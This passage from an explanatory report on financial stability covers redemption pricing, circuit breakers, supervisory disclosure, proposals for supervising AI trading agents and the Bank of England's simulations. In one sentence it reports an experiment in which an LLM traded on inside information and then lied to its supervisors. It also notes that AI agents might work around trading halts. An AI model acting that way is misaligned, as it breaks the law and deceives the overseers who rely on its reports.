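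Redemption pricing makes investors who redeem bear the cost of selling assets to pay them. In the fund studied by Anand and colleagues, an investor who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay her. If it paid her 0.8 instead, it would sell only her own share, worth 1, and those who stay would lose nothing. Each of them would get 2θ however many others left. An investor would then redeem only if 2θ were less than 0.8, so the switching point would fall from 0.572 to 0.40 and would not depend on what she expected others to do.

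There is evidence that this works outside the model. Dunhong Jin and colleagues (2022) found that corporate bond funds with such pricing had fewer redemptions during market stress. However, the cost of a sale is hard to estimate in a crisis, when few assets trade. If the fund charges too little, investors still have some reason to run. If the charge applies only after heavy outflows, as it now does for some US money market funds, investors can still gain by leaving just before it starts.

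Deposits are harder to price this way. A company uses its account to pay wages because $100 in the bank is worth $100, and a charge that appeared in bad times would make the account much less useful for that.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to check a rumor and buyers time to find money. During the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, a five-second pause in trading of the main stock-index future was enough for prices to start rising again. On four days in March 2020, US exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 index fell 7%. The fall did not reach 13%, the trigger for another halt, on any of those days.

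China's circuit breaker, by contrast, lasted four trading days in January 2016. It paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after 7%. On January 7 the market hit the second limit within minutes of reopening from the first pause, and regulators suspended the rule. The limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so at once. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen et al., 2024) shows in a model that prices become more volatile near such a limit and are more likely to reach it. A halt can therefore calm a market or make traders sell sooner, depending partly on how far prices can fall before trading stops.

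AI agents could make trading halts less effective. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, but they suspect that AI could anticipate the rules and work around them across markets. An agent that expects a halt in shares might sell futures or bonds instead.

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a safeguard, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a collapse. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. If the switch stopped only AI agents, exchanges would have to know which orders came from them, and the switch would also remove any agents that were buying. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026,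 *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Turning them all off at once could directly cause the same problem.

Governments have occasionally halted withdrawals from whole banking systems. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every US bank for a week. During the closure, Congress gave the government new emergency powers and officials promised to reopen only sound banks. When the banks reopened, customers brought back much of their cash. The closure gave the authorities time to change what depositors believed, but without the promise and the new powers it might only have delayed the run.

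### What supervisors should publish, and when

A supervisor's statement about a bank is a public signal, so its effect depends on its precision as well as its content. In the earlier example, depositors' private signals had a precision of 100 and c/b was 0.5. When the public signal had a precision of 16, there was a single outcome for every value of the news. If a supervisor publishes an estimate as precise as the private signals, there are three ranges:

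| Published estimate of the bank's strength | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | Depositors run |
| 0.21 to 0.79 | Either outcome, depending on what depositors expect of each other |
| Above 0.79 | Depositors stay |

A precise statement therefore protects clearly strong banks and exposes clearly weak ones. When a bank is in between, everyone learns from the statement that its survival depends on whether its creditors run.

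A supervisor's silence doesn't remove the public signal, because depositors may still hear a rumor. Suppose a bank's strength is 0.6, but a false rumor puts it at 0.4 with a precision of 16. As in the earlier example, the bank then fails. If the supervisor publishes the true 0.6 with a precision of 84, depositors combine it with the rumor into an estimate of 0.57 with a precision of 100. This moves the bank into the middle range, where it may survive.

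A guarantee of $95 on each $100 would make the bank safe by lowering the top of the middle range from 0.79 to 0.55. But the guarantee would also have stopped the run without the statement, since it lowers the run threshold under the rumor alone to about 0.01. In this model at least, information about a middling bank is a poor substitute for a guarantee.

In May 2009 US authorities published stress test results for the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, and confidence improved. European supervisors published the results of a milder test in July 2010, which Ireland's two largest banks passed. Within four months Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. This unreliable reassurance made investors trust later European results less.

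Agents can infer from an unscheduled midnight statement that the supervisor is worried, which they could not infer from the timing of a report published on a fixed date. Regular publication in calm periods also gives agents information to weigh against a later rumor. During a run, the most useful facts are probably those that change what a depositor could lose, such as the size of a bank's credit line at the central bank. Agents would need a way to verify the source, because a forged statement in the supervisor's name would be a very precise false signal.

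A supervisor could also disclose information to only part of the public. Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann (2008) showed that this can limit overreaction to precise information, because those who receive it know that many others haven't. With AI agents, it would be hard to keep the disclosure limited. If one vendor's model received the information, all its users' agents might act on it, and everyone else could see the withdrawals.

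### Danielsson and Uthemann's proposals

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities need tools as fast as the private sector's AI. They propose that authorities build or obtain their own AI systems, partly to counter false information planted to start a run. The authorities have to watch the whole system for weaknesses, and an attacker needs to find only one. They think authorities are more likely to form partnerships with private firms than to build systems entirely themselves, which would require large public investment. However, a supervisor that rented its system from a popular vendor would share the blind spots of the agents it monitored.

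They next propose a direct link between the authorities' AI and that of banks and funds. The authority would query each private system for its response to a planned intervention, add up the responses, send back the total and repeat the query until the responses stopped changing. The Bank of England has already run a similar two-round exercise with people. AI systems could do it faster and repeat it more often.

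In calm times, asking firms' AI systems what they would do could help supervisors discover that many firms plan to sell the same bonds. In a crisis it is risky, because a question such as "What would you do if we closed this bank?" is a public signal to every system that receives it. Each firm would also learn from the combined answers what the others intend to do, and in Angeletos and Werning's model such information can bring back multiple equilibria. Firms might also give misleading answers. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which an LLM told to obey securities law and maximize profits traded on inside information and then lied to its supervisors.

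They also suggest federated learning, in which firms train a model on their own data and share only the resulting parameters. This protects customers' privacy, and they expect shared designs and parameters to reduce private firms' speed advantage. But firms that use the combined model will make more of the same mistakes, which is one of the dangers the paper describes.

Under the boldest proposal, central bank lending or asset purchases would start automatically, without a meeting. If the central bank has promised to buy any amount of an asset at 90, an agent can no longer profit by selling at 100 and buying back at 80, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect agents not to coordinate on that plan.

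Every agent would know the figure of 90, so the trigger would become a shared signal. Whether it would encourage selling depends on what happens to those who wait. A gate cuts off their access to their money, so they have a reason to withdraw before it closes. With an unlimited promise to buy at 90, latecomers can still get 90, so they have less reason to hurry.

A limited promise works more like a gate. If agents hold $50 billion of the asset and the central bank will buy only $10 billion, the last to sell may not benefit from the promise, so agents could rush to sell as the price approaches 90. The central bank could avoid this by setting no limit, but it might then pay much more for the assets than they are worth, and investors who counted on the promise would take more risk beforehand.

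If the trigger applied to a single bank, every agent would also learn from its activation that the bank was in trouble. A facility that opened for all banks at once would reveal less. The trigger would also be safer if it depended on a measure that no trader could easily move, such as total withdrawals across many banks, rather than on one share price. These points are deductions from the theory, since neither *Ex Machina* nor FRAIL offered agents a facility of this kind.

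Danielsson and Uthemann want a register in which financial firms list the AI systems they use for critical functions. It could show that many banks rely on one model, but it would miss agents that belong to the banks' customers.

### What authorities have done so far

Some of these measures are law, while official work aimed specifically at AI agents is mostly research.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
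|---|---|
| Limited deposit insurance, central bank lending, 30-day liquidity rules, US trading halts, fees at some US money market funds | In force |
| UK reporting on financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers | Starts on March 18, 2027 |
| The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for adopting AI | Published, but not an international standard |
| Higher insurance for business payment accounts; a five-day liquidity test | US officials' proposals from 2023 and 2024 |
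| Automatic facilities, AI-to-AI links and a register of AI systems | Academic proposals |
| Market-wide halts for faulty AI; public goals in agents' objectives | Questions that the Bank of England is exploring |
| Simulations of herding by AI agents | Research under way |

The Bank of England has said the most about herding. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank was working with foreign partners on simulations of AI trading agents to find the conditions under which the agents' behavior becomes correlated and amplifies stress. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and asked for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden rejected the accusation but agreed that such tests were useful.

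The letter and the June speech both raise the possibility that agents' objectives could take account of public policy. A regulator could require this of every firm, which would remove the competitive pressure that discourages a single developer from doing it. The regulator would still have to decide how much a client should lose for the sake of others and check that the agents followed the instruction under stress.

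The main simulation is Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLMs manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information and move money, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. A project poster adds that they will examine stress and test interventions, then produce a working prototype and a report. The project page, last updated on June 4, gave no results, and on November 27 Business Quarter still described the work as continuing.

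Logos could fill part of a gap in the evidence, because it is designed to identify what makes agents act alike. But its agents choose investments, and the published plan doesn't mention depositors who lose money if others leave first. Logos also compares LLMs with fixed rules rather than with people, so it may not show whether replacing human managers would make selling more uniform.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have also surveyed financial firms about their use of agents. In the results, published in October, 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire used agents to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures are shares of firms, so they do not measure how much money the agents handle, and they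 exclude agents used by the firms' customers.

The reporting rules that start in March 2027 should help UK authorities see which suppliers many firms depend on. Britain also has a regime for supervising suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026 about which companies to include, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). The regime mainly addresses outages and disruption, but a model could give a million savers the same bad advice while running normally. The Bank of England acknowledges that the regime would only partially address some risks from the most advanced AI.

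International work has concentrated on how each firm manages its own AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the major economies, consulted on 12 "sound practices" from June 10 to July 22. It presented them as options for boards and senior managers to choose from, and asked whether they dealt adequately with AI agents (FSB, 2026). The topics include board oversight, model selection, data, explainability and human supervision (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the resulting framework in October.

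A bank that follows all 12 practices could still use the same well-tested model as its competitors. In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter. Supervisors can't detect that danger by checking one firm at a time, so they would have to test many firms' agents together in the same simulated crisis.
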